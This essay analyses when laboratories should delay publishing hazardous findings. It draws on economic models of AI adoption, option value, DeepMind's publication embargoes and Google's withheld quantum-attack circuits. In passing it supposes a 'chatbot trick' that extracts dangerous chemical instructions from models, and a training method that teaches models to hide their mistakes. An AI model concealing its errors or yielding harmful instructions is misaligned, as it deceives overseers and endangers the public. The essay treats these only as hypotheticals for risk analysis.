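Many people who favor early release argue that waiting reveals little, because a technology's harms mostly appear when people use it. Two economic models of AI adoption lead to different advice on this question, largely because they rest on opposite assumptions about how people learn.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which every industry can switch to a new technology. The new technology improves faster than the old one but may lead to a disaster, after which some of the industries that switched cannot switch back. Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at a random time, so each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever happen. If the chance is 20% at first and a disaster would take two years to arrive on average, the chance falls to 13% after one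 year without a disaster and to 5% after three. The best policy in the model is for industries where the damage would be small to adopt first, and for the others to follow as confidence grows.

In this model, society learns at the same speed no matter how few industries adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, arguing that people can gradually recognize many misuses of a technology before it is widespread. They leave the study of learning through early adoption to future work. Their assumption is reasonable for a finding that other people already use in some form, but not for a secret one. If nobody outside the laboratory knows the chatbot trick, a year without crimes that use it is no evidence that it is harmless.

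They also found that faster progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and when its benefits keep growing, a short delay gives up only a small part of them. This result doesn't carry over well to publication, because the technology in the model becomes more valuable while society waits, whereas most findings lose value.

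Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, made the opposite assumption, that people learn whether a technology is harmful only by using it. In his two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this during the first period equals the share of possible users who adopt it. Full adoption therefore shows for certain whether the technology is harmful. Gans calls this kind of learning "learning by doing" and the kind that Acemoglu and Lensman assume "lab learning".

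Suppose that each period of a release is worth +10 or −30, the same as publishing the chatbot trick, and that the second period counts for 85% as much as the first. Without learning, release is still worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If the developer can undo the release, learning by doing raises that limit to 38%. At a 30% chance of harm, the first period brings an expected loss of 2, but the developer continues only if the technology proves harmless, which adds an expected 0.85 × 0.7 × 10 = 5.95.

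Nobody can undo a publication, so a harmful one keeps doing harm in the second period. At a 20% chance of harm, releasing everything at once is worth 3.7, and releasing nothing until the second period is worth 1.7. Releasing to about 70% of users first, and to the rest only if no harm appears, is worth 4.17. At a 27% chance of harm, a full release would have a negative expected value, and a developer who could learn nothing from a first release should never release at all. A first release to 44% of users would still be worth about 0.66, because of what the developer might learn from it.

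The table shows the general pattern Gans worked out for how the prospect of learning changes the best amount to release in the first period. An optimist here is someone who, on present knowledge, expects the release to do more good than harm. For a finding, this means that V0 is positive.

| | Release can be undone | Release cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Release more | Optimists release less, pessimists may release more |
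| Lab learning | No change | Optimists release less, no change for pessimists |

Publication belongs in the right-hand column. The claim that people learn about harm only through use is therefore a weaker argument for early release than its supporters tend to assume. A laboratory with a positive V0 should still hold something back at first. A laboratory with a slightly negative V0, which would otherwise publish nothing, might gain by publishing a little.

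Even this depends on being able to release a finding on a small scale. In Gans's model, both the harm and the chance of noticing it grow in proportion to the number of users. That is plausible for a product launched in one city, but a published finding can spread from one reader to everyone, and one malicious reader may be enough to cause the harm. A laboratory can limit the damage by sharing the finding only with trusted organizations, which could show whether developers can repair their models. The laboratory still wouldn't learn whether or how criminals would use the finding, because they wouldn't have access to it.

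Gans expects learning in the lab to work best where the lab resembles the outside world, as in tests of drugs or building materials, and worst where the effects of AI depend on how people respond to it. What can be learned about a withheld finding varies in the same way. Specialists can determine in private whether a set of extracted instructions works. The danger of GPT-2, however, depended on what propagandists would choose to do. Cornell's researchers could measure how many readers believed a fake article, but their experiments could not show how many people would start producing such articles.

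### Paying for a small trial

Besides publishing or waiting passively, a laboratory can spend a little on a pilot and decide later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, the 2026 model of how companies adopt AI, includes this third option.

Suppose that installing an AI system costs a company 10. If the company installs one today, it earns 6 this year and, because the system cannot take advantage of newer models, still only 6 next year, for a profit of 2. A system installed next year will earn either 7 or 15, with equal odds. A company that waits will install it only in the better case, for a profit of 5 half the time, or 2.5 on average. Suppose also that a pilot would make the company 20% better at using AI. In the better case it would earn 18 instead of 15, and its average profit would rise to 4 before the cost of the pilot. If the pilot costs 1, the average profit is 3, which is more than the company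 would get by waiting without a pilot or by installing the system today. If the pilot costs more than 1.5, the company would do better to wait without one.

The general result is that a pilot is better than waiting exactly when the value of the ability it builds outweighs the pilot's downsides. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* stresses that high uncertainty alone does not justify a pilot.

For a finding, the equivalent of a pilot is a small confidential project. The laboratory could ask specialists to test the chatbot trick, or work out which details it could safely leave out of a paper. A test can be worth more than the pilot in the model, because it may also show that the laboratory should not publish at all. But the company in the model can abandon its pilot and lose only what it spent, while a laboratory that shares a finding with outsiders could lose control of it, and has to weigh that risk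 against the value of the test. OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues describe a trade-off between the number of partners and the likelihood that a hack or leak would release the model early. The laboratory should therefore involve only as many people as the test needs. For type H, though, even one more laboratory with the strain would have been a great improvement.

### What to write down before waiting

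Before delaying publication, a laboratory should be able to write down what information it is waiting for, who will produce it, by when, and which result would change its decision. Waiting "until the risks are better understood" leaves all of this unspecified. The laboratory with the chatbot trick could write that three chemists will test the instructions by the end of March, and that it will publish only if the instructions prove useless.

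Arnon's team planned to publish the sequence once there was an antitoxin. But it had not given the strain to the people who could have told it that an antitoxin already existed, and it had set no date. One of the journal's editors said in 2013 that work on an antitoxin was under way but that nobody could say when it would be ready. Keim later suggested that restricted data could come with a sunset clause requiring their eventual release. Automatic release seems reckless for a finding that may still be dangerous, but a fixed date for reconsidering the decision would prevent a delay from continuing merely because nobody had ended it.

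The date also has to come before others are likely to publish the same finding. In March 2019, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and researchers together, held an exercise with OpenAI in which AI researchers played a company's publication review panel. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley report in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that a recurring thought was that refusing to publish might delay similar work by only a few months or years. A laboratory that expects others to publish within a year would gain little from withholding its finding for a three-year study.

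The hardest question to answer honestly is which result would change the decision, because a laboratory may order tests after it has already made up its mind. It helps to write the answer down before the results come in and show it to someone who disagrees.

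## Can a decision to withhold always be reversed later?

A laboratory that withholds a finding is usually still free to publish it a year later. But by then the paper may no longer be useful, and the laboratory may have found that it earns more by keeping the finding secret.

### Reversing a decision too late

Schubert and Garfinkel (2017), in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, made the general case for putting off final decisions. They were writing for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and their examples were whether it should grow large or take sides in politics. A movement can take sides more easily than it can become neutral again, so staying neutral keeps both options open. If it is very unsure which is better, it often has reason to wait.

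One definition of a decision's reversibility is the inverse of the direct cost of going back. If going back is impossible, the cost is infinite and the reversibility is zero. By this measure, the reversibility of publication is close to zero, while a laboratory can undo a decision to withhold by writing and posting a paper.

Direct cost covers only the switch itself, though. Suppose a laboratory withholds a paper warning about a model until the developer has shut the model down. Posting the paper then takes no more work than it would have a year earlier, so the decision to withhold was fully reversible by this definition, but reversing it no longer helps anybody. Schubert and Garfinkel address this problem separately, saying that option value may not matter much when the best opportunities are fleeting. They also describe option value as a kind of capacity, which its owner may or may not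 use.

Michael Aird, a writer in the same movement, expanded on these limits in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* (2023). He often heard people argue for delaying an action because it was irreversible and they could still take it later. One of his examples was public discussion of topics that carry information hazards. He replied that both premises are matters of degree. The effects of an "irreversible" action may fade, or the same thing might have happened anyway. For example, a published chatbot trick stops being dangerous once developers retire the models it works on, whereas a recipe for a toxin can stay dangerous for generations. The action available later is also never quite the same. Its benefits often shrink with delay, and sometimes the opportunity disappears.

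Aird saw a weaker case for waiting than the one he kept hearing. He recognized only two reasons to delay, learning more and waiting for a better moment. He thought that people usually do learn something, though how much varies a lot, and that actions become less beneficial with time more often than they become more beneficial.

### Two losses that nobody can undo

Some safety results are useful mainly before developers build a particular system. If a laboratory discovers that a common training method teaches models to hide their mistakes, a developer that learns this before training can change the method, but one that learns it afterwards has to retrain the model or live with the flaw. Harm to people left without a warning is even more clearly permanent, because someone who loses their savings through the web server flaw does not get them back when the finder publishes.

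Environmental economists have studied decisions in which both acting and waiting are irreversible. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000), Robert Pindyck pointed out that if a government makes power companies buy equipment to cut emissions, the money cannot be recovered if the damage turns out to be slight. That is a reason to wait, but waiting may allow damage that cannot be repaired. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis overlooks both kinds of irreversibility, so it can favor acting too early or too late.

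Charles Kolstad argued in *Fundamental Irreversibilities in Stock Externalities* (1996) that the permanence of emissions is a reason to cut more today only if people might later learn something that makes them want to take back past emissions. The laboratory with the chatbot trick has a 20% chance of regretting publication if it publishes now, and an 80% chance of wishing it had published a year earlier if it waits. Regret over waiting is more likely, but usually much smaller.

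In Pindyck's model, greater uncertainty favored waiting, because adopting a policy committed society to a large cost at once, while a short delay added only a little pollution. A short delay in publishing also tends to lose little, unless it runs past a date after which the finding is much less useful.

Suppose the finding about hidden mistakes has the same odds and values as the chatbot trick, and that the harm would come from people using it to train deceptive models. Of the +10 that a harmless finding is worth, 6 comes from developers who would change a generation of models that they will start training in six months, and only 4 from later uses. The imperfect test takes a year. Publishing now is still worth 2. Leaving out the 15% yearly loss to keep the sums simple, waiting for the test is worth much less:

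0.72 × 4 − 0.08 × 30 = 0.48

Without the deadline, waiting would have been worth 4.8. The laboratory should now publish at once, even though the test is as accurate as before and publication is just as irreversible. If the specialists could finish in five months, the laboratory should wait for them. If nobody knew exactly when training would start, it should still wait unless the chance of missing the deadline was above about 65%. A perfect test would be worth waiting for even if the laboratory was certain to miss the deadline, since 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.

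An average loss rate ρ would hide all this because it spreads the loss evenly over the year. A laboratory needs to ask whether the benefits depend on a date and, if so, whether its answer will arrive before then.

### When the authors leave

Publishing a finding requires people who can explain the experiments and repeat them if a reviewer objects, and those people change jobs. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported the data company Zeki's analysis of AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Of the 29 named authors on the AlphaFold2 paper, 13 have left DeepMind. The *Financial Times* had reported that DeepMind reassigned most of the original authors to other projects in the year before July 2026.

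Because DeepMind had published AlphaFold2, other scientists could keep using the work after its authors left. If DeepMind had kept it secret, the company would have had to reconstruct parts of it from files and the memories of those who stayed. A laboratory that expects a long delay can reduce this problem by having the authors write the full paper before they start anything else.

Former employees may not be free to publish the finding themselves. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in November 2026 DeepMind employees in London objected to contracts that forbid them to criticize the company. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* reports that the ban lasts for life. Google told employees it does not apply the ban to people who have left, and it removed the part covering former employees from new contracts. Employees want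 it removed from old contracts too. These clauses are separate from the company's rules on publishing research, and British law protects some disclosures in the public interest. Still, a researcher who thinks a former employer has withheld a warning for too long might well hesitate to say so.

### Options that nobody exercises

Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal raised a deeper objection in *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004). A financial option has an expiry date and a publicly known price, so its owner knows when to use it or let it lapse. A company that invests in a new technology often has neither. If the first customers don't want the product, managers can look for other customers or change the product. No single result proves that the project will fail, so the company carries on when the theory assumes it would stop.

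A decision to keep withholding a finding may well be harder to reverse than a decision to continue a business project. No test can show that a finding is harmless in every possible use, so a cautious reviewer can always propose another test. Withholding also needs no yearly budget, so nobody has to justify it at a budget review.

Waiting may not be worthwhile if the laboratory is unlikely to reverse a decision to withhold. Waiting a year for the imperfect test is worth 4.08 if the laboratory acts on the result, but nothing if it stays silent whatever the test shows. Publishing today is worth 2, so the laboratory should wait only if it is at least 49% likely to follow the test.

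Some people make the same assumption when they argue for leaving the decision about settling space to our descendants, who will supposedly be better placed to make it. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* disputes how much weight that argument deserves. An option is valuable only to the extent that whoever holds it later will use it well.

Schubert and Garfinkel seem to predict eventual publication rather than endless delay. They argue that if a movement keeps getting the chance to take a hard-to-reverse step, and the probability that it does so never falls below some minimum above zero, it will almost certainly take the step eventually. A laboratory with a 2% chance of deciding to publish each month would have a 70% chance of publishing within five years. But if the 2% halved every year as the authors left and interest faded, there would be no such minimum, and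 the chance that the laboratory would ever publish would be only about 38%. Which prediction is right depends on whether anyone keeps reconsidering the decision.

The best reply to Adner and Levinthal is to set the decision rule and a date in advance, which gives the option something like an expiry date. They anticipated this reply and pointed out that strict stopping criteria make it harder to take advantage of surprises. For instance, the specialists might find that the extracted instructions are useless but that the same trick works on a newer model with far more knowledge of chemistry. A sensible rule would allow an extension for new evidence of danger, but not for a new worry about evidence the laboratory already had.

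The rule also has to cover what happens if nobody has decided by the date. In the chatbot example, publishing by default would be worth 1.7, while staying silent by default would be worth nothing. With publication as the default, waiting for the test would be worthwhile even if the laboratory were only 13% likely to follow the result. But at a 40% chance of harm, publishing by default after a year would be worth −5.1. The safer default is whatever the laboratory would have done on the first day if it had expected to learn nothing.

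### When secrecy pays

So far the laboratory has cared only about the total good and harm a finding does. A company also has its own interests, which can make waiting look valuable when the public gains nothing from it.

With no test available, a year's delay lowers the value of publishing the chatbot trick from 2 to 1.7. Suppose the year of secrecy also brings the company 0.5 in sales that would otherwise have gone to competitors. Even if the company cares about the public as much as about its own profits, it will value waiting at 2.2 and delay, and it can describe the delay as caution. Because the competitors lose the same 0.5, society as a whole is still 0.3 worse off, so the option value of waiting is negative for society even though it is positive for the company.

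Most AI companies have little commercial reason to publish. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) describes a study, led by the Stanford scientist John Ioannidis, of 317 private AI companies that had been worth over $1 billion. At more than half, no researcher had ever been first or corresponding author of a paper or preprint. The count excludes blog posts and technical reports, which many of the companies prefer. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, explained that patents protect what drug companies publish, whereas AI companies often gain little from disclosure. The standard warning is Google's 2017 paper on the design behind today's language models. Google patented parts of the design, but according to the ethicist Mohamed Abdalla, nobody has paid Google for it.

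Google DeepMind is the best-documented case of a large laboratory becoming more secretive. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with seven current and former researchers, that DeepMind had made its internal review stricter and introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the researchers said the aim was to protect the company's lead. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers altogether, including comparisons that made its Gemini models look bad. It also blocked some that revealed weaknesses in other companies' systems, to avoid seeming hostile.

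DeepMind answered that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. It acknowledged that the policy had changed.

Option value explains little of this. A fixed-length embargo ends on the same date regardless of what anyone has learned, so it suits a company that wants a head start better than one that is waiting for evidence. For a paper about a weakness in Gemini, six months might also give engineers time to fix it. But a table that ranks Gemini second poses no risk of misuse. And if another company's model has a dangerous flaw, the cautious response is to notify that company privately rather than drop the subject.

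In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, said that commercial pressure kept companies from sharing some work as openly, which was "a shame" but understandable (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). He did not present this secrecy as caution, though he also thought slower progress might be good. Secrecy for profit could therefore benefit society if it slowed the development of dangerous capabilities, but people at other top laboratories told Albergotti that it made no difference because researchers change employers so often.

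It is unclear from Hassabis's remarks or Nolan's August 2026 article whether the six-month embargo is still in force. Nolan reports that DeepMind began losing more researchers around the time it tightened the rules. One researcher had told the *Financial Times* that being unable to publish was "a career killer". But competitors were also offering large salaries and shares that might soon be very valuable, so the figures can't show how much the embargo contributed.

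### Who designs the test

A decision rule fixed in advance depends on the quality of the evidence it uses, and the people who produce that evidence may prefer delay. In *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020) modeled this situation with a principal, who decides when to take an irreversible action, and an agent, who chooses which tests to run and when. The agent cannot lie or hide a result, but can choose a test that is unlikely to settle the question.

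Suppose a company's publication committee has to decide whether to publish the chatbot trick. With a 20% chance of harm and no further information, the committee would publish. The product division, which would like to keep the trick secret, offers a quick test it designed, with these results for every 100 findings.

| | Pass the test | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless (80) | 20 | 60 |
| Harmful (20) | 0 | 20 |

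The test sounds strict because it flags every harmful finding, but it also flags three quarters of the harmless ones. Of the 80 flagged findings, 20 are harmful, which is exactly the 25% at which publishing stops being worthwhile, so the committee withholds them all. It publishes the other 20, for an average value of 20 × 10 ÷ 100 = 2, the same as if it had published everything without a test. Dividing the findings this way has raised the chance of withholding from zero to 80% with no gain in value, even though the committee was told nothing false. A committee can protect itself by asking for the rate of false alarms as well as the rate of misses.

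When the decision can wait for several rounds, an agent who strongly prefers delay releases information a little at a time, which Orlov and colleagues call "pipetting". The agent stays quiet while the principal is inclined to wait anyway, and runs another partly informative test only when she is about to act. A drug company might do this when a regulator is considering a recall, by running trials that are unlikely to uncover side effects. A promise to reveal everything on a later date would give the principal a reason to wait, but she can believe it only if her interests and the agent's are close enough.

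In the model, an agent who wants the principal to act early reveals everything at once, good and bad. This suggests letting the researchers who are most eager to publish design the tests, provided they cannot hide the results. In a real laboratory, however, they might run five tests and report only the most favorable one.

Drug companies can make a promise of later disclosure more believable by outsourcing trials to research organizations. The model predicts that outsourced trials will be more informative on average but come later. AI developers also use outside evaluators. But according to a Reuters investigation described in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what those evaluators can publish, out of concern for trade secrets. An evaluator can protect a developer's trade secrets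 and still be independent, but not if the developer can suppress the test results.

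## What does waiting cost in safety benefits and credibility?

The earlier calculations used a loss rate ρ of 15% a year to keep the arithmetic easy. A realistic figure depends on who would use the finding and what they would do differently. Most of the loss comes from other people doing safety work later or with worse information. The rest comes from damage to the laboratory's credibility, which can last longer than the delay.

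### Counting the months

Suppose a developer finds a technique for detecting when a model deceives its users. Publishing it now would give other developers 10 units of benefit, spread evenly over the 80 months until better methods replace it. Each month of delay loses 0.125 units, so a year's delay loses 1.5 units, or 15% of the total.

Benefits that depend on a date have to be counted separately. Suppose that 1 of the 10 depends on warning a developer within five months, and that the other 9 arrives in equal monthly amounts. The loss is the monthly benefit times the months of delay, plus anything that later publication cannot recover:

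Three-month delay: 3 × 0.1125 = 0.34

Twelve-month delay: 12 × 0.1125 + 1 = 2.35

This method assumes that the technique goes out of date on the same date regardless of when the laboratory publishes it. If researchers would develop better techniques only after reading about this one, delay would mostly postpone the benefits, and the loss would be much smaller.

Partial disclosure can recover some of the loss. The laboratory could announce which models deceive their users, and when, without explaining how it found out. Suppose that developers who believed the announcement could do 80% of the useful work, but only half of them believed it. They would then get 40% of the benefit during the delay, and a year's loss would fall from 1.5 to 0.9. If the laboratory had evidence that convinced 90% of them, the loss would fall to 0.42. The laboratory should therefore be willing to spend up to the difference,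 0.48, on producing that evidence.

### Claims without evidence

If a laboratory says it has made a dangerous discovery but will not show it to anyone, outsiders cannot check the claim. It may be true, but it may also be a mistake or an advertisement for how advanced the laboratory's models are. People who suspect advertising will probably take the next warning less seriously too.

Suppose the laboratory with the chatbot trick expects its future warnings to be worth 5 in total, and announcing the trick without evidence would make a tenth of its audience stop listening. The laboratory would lose 0.5, more than the 0.30 it loses directly from a year's delay. Waiting for the imperfect test would then be worth 3.58 instead of 4.08, which is still better than the 2 from publishing at once. A laboratory that tells nobody about the trick avoids this loss, unless people later learn that it withheld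 something they needed to know.

### How observers interpret silence

Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, modeled a company that knows more about its AI system than the public, which learns about the system only from what the company publishes, such as test results and release notes. The company can improve the system with a "patch", which is cheap and easy to reverse, or a "pivot", such as a new base model, which is more expensive and harder to reverse. It also controls how often it publishes, and everyone can see when it has stopped. Buyers adopt the system once their opinion of it is high enough.

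If controlling publication is cheap enough, the company's best strategy is to announce short periods of silence around its decisions to patch or pivot. Observers expect no news during these periods, so its absence does not surprise them. Their opinion follows the path set by the last publication, without the jumps that new results would cause.

Announcing a delay in advance can keep outsiders from taking silence as evidence of bad results. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a laboratory's latest safety test went badly, and believe that it publishes 90% of good results but only 30% of bad ones. If the laboratory says nothing, their estimate should rise to 0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.08), or 64%. If it had said beforehand that it would publish nothing this quarter whatever the result, they would have no reason to move from 20%.

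The laboratory has to commit to a quiet period before it knows the result. If it announced one only when it would otherwise have hidden something, outsiders would be back at 64%. The terms of the announcement also matter. In one version of Buhai's model, silence reveals that the company's private information lies within a certain range, and Buhai makes this effect negligible by making the range very small. If a laboratory promised to go quiet whenever it found something dangerous, its silence would reveal each discovery. A rule that applies to every paper, such as a fixed review period, reveals much less.

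The model's predictions are still untested. Buhai proposes checking whether companies publish less just before major releases. The quiet periods in the model are also short, so a laboratory that plans to say nothing for a year can take little reassurance from it.

Unexplained silence can harm defenders even when they don't suspect anyone of hiding bad results. At the end of 2025, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson warned that researchers who estimate how large a quantum computer must be to break today's encryption would at some point stop publishing, and might already have stopped. If they stopped without saying so, defenders could not tell whether progress had slowed or continued in secret.

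### Google's hidden circuits

Three months later, a Google team did stop publishing the details, but it announced the decision. Its finding was about quantum computing, not AI, but the case is useful because the people involved left an unusually full public record of what withholding gained and lost.

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and much of the web's traffic. Ordinary computers cannot work out a private key from its public key in any reasonable time, but a large enough quantum computer, which does not exist yet, could do so using Shor's algorithm. Researchers estimate the resources an attack would need in logical qubits, which are error-corrected units of quantum memory, and Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long the attack takes.

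Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, reported two quantum circuits, or sequences of operations, for breaking the elliptic curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The best earlier design for speed needed about 200 million gates and far more qubits. The team estimated that its circuits could run on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than before, and that such a machine could find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key.

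Google's researchers had previously published such work in full, including their circuits for breaking RSA, another widely used system. This time they withheld the circuits because they believed detailed instructions might now help attackers. They still published the estimates, because people who overestimate the difficulty of an attack may put off replacing vulnerable systems. Babbush and colleagues argued that withholding for longer is justified because elliptic-curve cryptography is much harder to replace than an ordinary software flaw is to fix.

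They also had to convince people that the estimates were credible. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, wrote that a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence, so an unsupported claim that someone could break it might do damage. They said Google had also discussed the disclosure with the US government.

### Proving a result without showing it

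The team's solution was a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The security company Trail of Bits gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. The proof shows that the program ran correctly and produced 5, but doesn't reveal whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

In Google's proof, the secret input was a circuit. The program ran it on 9,024 random cases, checked the answers, and confirmed that the circuit stayed within stated limits on qubits and gates. The program generated the cases from the circuit, so the team could not pick cases that suited its design. It tested only point addition, the step that accounts for most of the work in an attack, but the totals for a full attack follow from that by known arithmetic. The proof did not cover the assumptions about future hardware behind the estimates of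 500,000 physical qubits and nine minutes.

Two weeks later, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* described how the company had forged a better result. Google's program did not check that every instruction was of a permitted type. Keegan Ryan, who found the flaws, wrote instructions that performed a Toffoli gate without being counted. He could also use the same qubit as input and output, which let his circuit erase information, something real quantum gates cannot do. Google's verification software accepted his forged proof that the circuit used 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates.

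Google fixed the program, and the flaws did not affect Google's scientific claims. But for two weeks the proof had been weaker evidence than it seemed, and anyone who believed the estimates was relying partly on Google's reputation. Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs move the need for trust from scientific experts to software and the people who write it. Ryan could find the flaws only because Google had published its simulator with thorough instructions.

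### What defenders did with the estimates

The replacement for elliptic-curve cryptography is post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attacks from both quantum and ordinary computers. On 7 April 2026, a week after Google's announcement, Cloudflare (2026), a company that carries a large share of web traffic, set 2029 as its target for moving all its products to post-quantum cryptography. It cited Google's result and said it had received a proof but not the algorithm. It also cited an estimate published the same day by another company, Oratomic, which it considered the bigger breakthrough. Oratomic had also deliberately left out crucial details.

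Google announced its own 2029 target on 25 March, six days before the paper came out (SiliconANGLE, *Google sets 2029 timeline for post-quantum cryptography migration*, 2026). Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* attributed the target to progress in hardware, error correction and estimates for factoring. The company's staff presumably knew about the new circuits, but the post does not mention them.

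In June, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) required federal agencies to move their most sensitive systems to post-quantum encryption by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. Goldberg and Voci, in *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone*, compare this with 2024 guidance that would have disallowed the old methods by 2035. The order mentions no research result, so it is unclear whether Google's paper influenced it.

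Cloudflare's response is the clearest evidence that the estimates were useful without the circuits. To choose a date, the company needed to know how soon an attack might be possible, not how to build one. Withholding the circuits probably reduced the safety benefit very little.

The earlier silence may have lost more time. Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who found the improvement, wrote in June 2026 that he had found it a year earlier, roughly ten months before the team published anything. If Cloudflare had set the same target in June 2025, it would have had about 55 months to meet it instead of 45. The comparison is rough, because Google's result alone might not have persuaded Cloudflare to set that target. Gidney also says he often takes months to write up his work, so the argument over whether to publish may account for only part of the delay.

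The proof could show that the hidden circuits existed, but it could not settle disagreements about motives. According to Cryptonewz's *Bitcoin bulls scramble for post-quantum protection as Google drops bombshell paper* (2026), the investor Haseeb Qureshi called the decision to hide them "very atypical" and took it as a sign that Google considered the threat serious. Atlas21's *bitcoin and quantum computing fud courtesy of google and the ethereum foundation* suggested there was an agenda, noting that Justin Drake, who co-wrote the paper, was also the architect of the Ethereum Foundation's plan for moving to post-quantum cryptography, which had come out a week before.

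### The secret lasts two months

On 1 June 2026, Schrottenloher, of the French computer science institute Inria, published matching circuits with a full explanation and the code in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. He wanted his results to be fully reproducible, like those in earlier papers in the field, and left the debate over Google's reasons to others.

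The table compares his circuits with Google's. An attack performs 28 point additions and uses about 0.2 million extra gates each time to load the points. It also needs about 16 more qubits than a single addition.

| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates, one addition | Toffoli gates, whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 81 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | 72 million |
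| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 64 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 58 million |

Schrottenloher used about 1.5% more qubits than Google and about 10% fewer gates. His open circuits also settled whether such an attack was possible at this size. The consultant Marin Ivezic writes in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) that the open circuits closed the "trust gap" between Google's claim and the evidence.

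He could start from published work. Gidney (2026) explained in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that the team had published the key technique a few months before the proof, in a paper about a different quantum algorithm. The hardest part of point addition is multiplying and dividing large numbers. The technique saves memory by recording the steps of a calculation in a compact list and replaying them later. Gidney wrote that the team knew anyone could uncover its secret by reading its earlier papers and putting "two and two together". He had not expected the secret to last the year.

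### Should Google have published everything?

Gidney concluded that researchers in his position should "just publish openly". He argued that proofs like Google's will fail to keep such findings secret because they attract attention, reveal that a solution exists, and identify someone who knows it.

Quantum computing is a small field, and Gidney thought publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. He said the Google paper had directly led to a public contest to improve point addition. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes such a contest, in which more than 100 people used AI agents to search for better circuits. Circuits were scored by multiplying the number of qubits by the number of gates, and by 26 July the best score was 1.50 billion, half of Google's 2.99 billion. The contest's task was slightly easier than Google's, but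 Long and colleagues also built a version suited to a full attack, with 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates, both fewer than Google's. Drake, who had helped write the Google paper, also co-wrote *ECDSA.Fail*.

It is hard to say how much of this attention came from the secrecy. A fully open paper on how to steal bitcoins in nine minutes would also have attracted many people and given them a better starting point. The contestants also relied on the published record-and-replay technique. But Qureshi's reaction suggests that hiding the circuits made the result seem more important.

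Gidney argued, as Bostrom did about the nuclear bomb, that knowing a solution exists makes it easier to find. His example is George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. But an open paper would also have revealed that better circuits existed, so this is a reason to publish nothing, rather than to release the circuits along with the estimate. If Google had published nothing, Cloudflare would not have had the estimate.

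Gidney's remaining worry is that criminals or governments could force the holder of a secret to reveal it. He thought this would make such a proof "idiotic" in a world that already had powerful quantum computers. In 2026 nobody had a machine that could run the circuits, so there was little to gain by threatening anyone. The danger is more immediate for an AI finding that works on existing computers, such as the web server flaw. Publishing that flaw in full would remove the reason to threaten its finder but would also give the flaw to every attacker.

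Gidney's conclusion seems right for Google's finding. The team gained about two months of secrecy, but no attacker could have used the circuits then, and the team had already published most of the technique. For the same reasons, the case is a poor test of withholding in general. Two months of secrecy might help much more if attackers could use a finding immediately and its main idea were still unpublished.

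Withholding the circuits may also have slowed work on better estimates. By November, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cited designs for the full attack that needed 24.9 to 28.2 million gates, on 1,380 to 2,022 logical qubits. A planner relying on Google's figures would by then have overestimated the work in an attack by a factor of two or more. If Google had released its circuits in March, other researchers might have reached these numbers a little sooner, by two months at most if they were waiting for an open design.

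Before withholding a finding, a laboratory can avoid part of Google's problem by checking how much its published papers already reveal. It could give those papers to a capable researcher outside the project and ask them to solve the same problem. If the researcher succeeds within a few weeks, the laboratory has little left to withhold.

### Cheaper ways to be believed

A zero-knowledge proof works only for claims that a computer program can check. Google's claim suited it well, because a program could run the circuit and count the gates. Someone who found a flaw in a web server might likewise be able to prove that a certain input makes the server reveal a password. The chatbot trick is less suitable, since someone who knows chemistry has to judge whether the extracted instructions work.

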